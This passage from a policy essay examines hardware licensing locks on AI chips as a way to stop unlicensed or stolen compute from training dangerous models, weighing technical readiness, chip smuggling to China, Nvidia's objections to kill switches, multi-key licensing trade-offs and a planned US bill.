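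*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a lower standard, in which tampering is possible but leaves evidence for inspectors. That is reasonable for a data centre that inspectors visit, but it doesn't help with a stolen chip in a place they don't know about. Against non-economically motivated actors, the lock itself therefore has to prevent tampering.

### What exists now

The same paper, published in April 2026, rates how close each mechanism is to use. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it.

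| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Licence checks using security features already in commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licence checks that resist a determined state | Requires R&D |
| Secure meters on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

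Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for simple licensing. It makes customers buy a licence to unlock some of a chip's functions, but Intel's customers have much less reason to attack the lock than someone planning a catastrophe would.

The paper cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ammann and Dalrymple think a three-year programme could produce a mature prototype for about $30 million, less than the price of 1,000 H100s with their servers. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but manufacturers would still have to adopt the result.

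### Chips without a lock

The stock of unlocked chips keeps growing. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to chips already sold, including the H100, within a year. Owners who want to keep their warranty or access to new chips might install it, but someone hiding chips would not.

Existing chips may also lack the memory for short licences. A chip has to record used licences in permanent memory, and Petrie guesses that it has only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, 60 spare bits would cover five years of monthly licences, while weekly licences would take about 260. The chip could instead request fresh permission from the regulator whenever it started, but this makes the system more complicated.

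Old chips eventually fail, but until then better algorithms make them more useful. At the current threefold yearly improvement, a model that would take 16 H100s five years to train if training began today would take them about 20 months if it began a year from now. Unlocked chips that are too few to train a dangerous model today could therefore become enough before they wear out.

A lock on American chips would also have no effect on chips from other makers. It could have a large effect in China at first. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips supply 22% of the country's AI computing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Working locks would have stopped those chips. But Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's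 AI chip market by 2030. By the time locked American chips were common, the Chinese government would have little need for them.

Aarne and Petrie propose an international scheme that covers every major maker of AI chips. They accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they expect the scheme to control only the most powerful models. This control could keep a secret project from overtaking the leading developers, but it would not be enough to stop a group that needs only a narrow biological model.

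### Licensed chips in harmful hands

A lock also doesn't stop anyone who holds a valid licence. Petrie leaves regulators to decide who gets one and says they could ask applicants for their location and purpose. Aum ran computer businesses, so it would probably have had plausible answers. People who rent chips wouldn't have to apply, because the cloud company would hold the licence.

FlexHEG could do more here because it can restrict what a chip computes as well as whether it runs. A licensed owner could still use the chips for business but could not start a training run above the limit. The 30-hour fine-tuning job described earlier is far below any such limit. Encrypting a model's weights might prevent others from fine-tuning it if its developer keeps it private, but not if people have already downloaded it.

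### The dispute over backdoors

The political objections may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

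Within days, Nvidia denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have a kill switch, and said they should not have one. The company argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a shutdown could be dangerous. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

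The denial doesn't seem to have reassured Beijing, which has since blocked sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200, although Washington had approved the sales. Security may not be the main reason, since BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) also mentions support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade.

Some of Nvidia's criticism applies less to licences than to secret backdoors. The owner would know about the licence, and the regulator could not use it to read data or send the chip commands. A rule could also exempt scanners and radar by covering only the chips used in AI data centres. But the parking-brake comparison still fits, because the purpose of a licence is to let someone else stop the chip.

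The regulator's private key is a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key if it were built into the chip's circuits. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several regulators to sign each licence. A thief would then have to steal several keys, and no government could license a forbidden project by itself.

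However, when governments share control of licensing, requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but easier to block. Suppose nine governments each hold a key and a licence needs six signatures. A thief must steal six keys, but any four governments can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, a thief would need every key, but any one government could shut down the chips. If three signatures were enough, it would take seven governments to block a licence, but any three could license whatever they liked.

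*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement, because many states will not accept that much foreign leverage over their computing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a secure processor. Every chip would be fitted with both, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. This would guard against a hidden backdoor in either processor, but it would not settle who decides when to withhold a licence.

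As a safeguard against abuse, Petrie and colleagues propose letting owners return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size, so that governments could never force harsher rules on them. But this would also protect thieves. If the cap were 16 H100s, as in the draft treaty, stolen chips could keep working indefinitely in clusters of that size, which would be enough to train a narrow biological model.

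Accidents could also stop chips. If the regulator's systems failed, each chip would run only until its licence expired, so a weekly licence gives engineers at most a week to fix the problem. Petrie would send licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices in an emergency, and keep backup copies of the signing keys in several places, since losing them all would permanently disable the chips. If each chip's tamper sensor went off by mistake once in ten years on average, a site with 100,000 chips would permanently lose about 27 a day. Longer licences and less sensitive sensors would make accidents rarer, but would also help thieves.

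### Foster's planned bill

In May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Stopping unlicensed chips was technically harder, and the Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, would only locate chips. In November 2026, Foster said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

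Nvidia's own account of smuggling strengthens the case for such a bill. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with its chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If a licence expired, the last holder would have to go to the regulator to renew it, even if the manufacturer no longer knew who had the chip after several resales.

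Foster has not published a text, and the short description leaves open the most important detail, which is whether a chip would need a current licence to run offline. A chip that checks its licence only when it connects to a network might never have to check it in an isolated cluster. To limit a hidden training run, the licence would have to expire, and the chip would have to stop without a new one, even offline.
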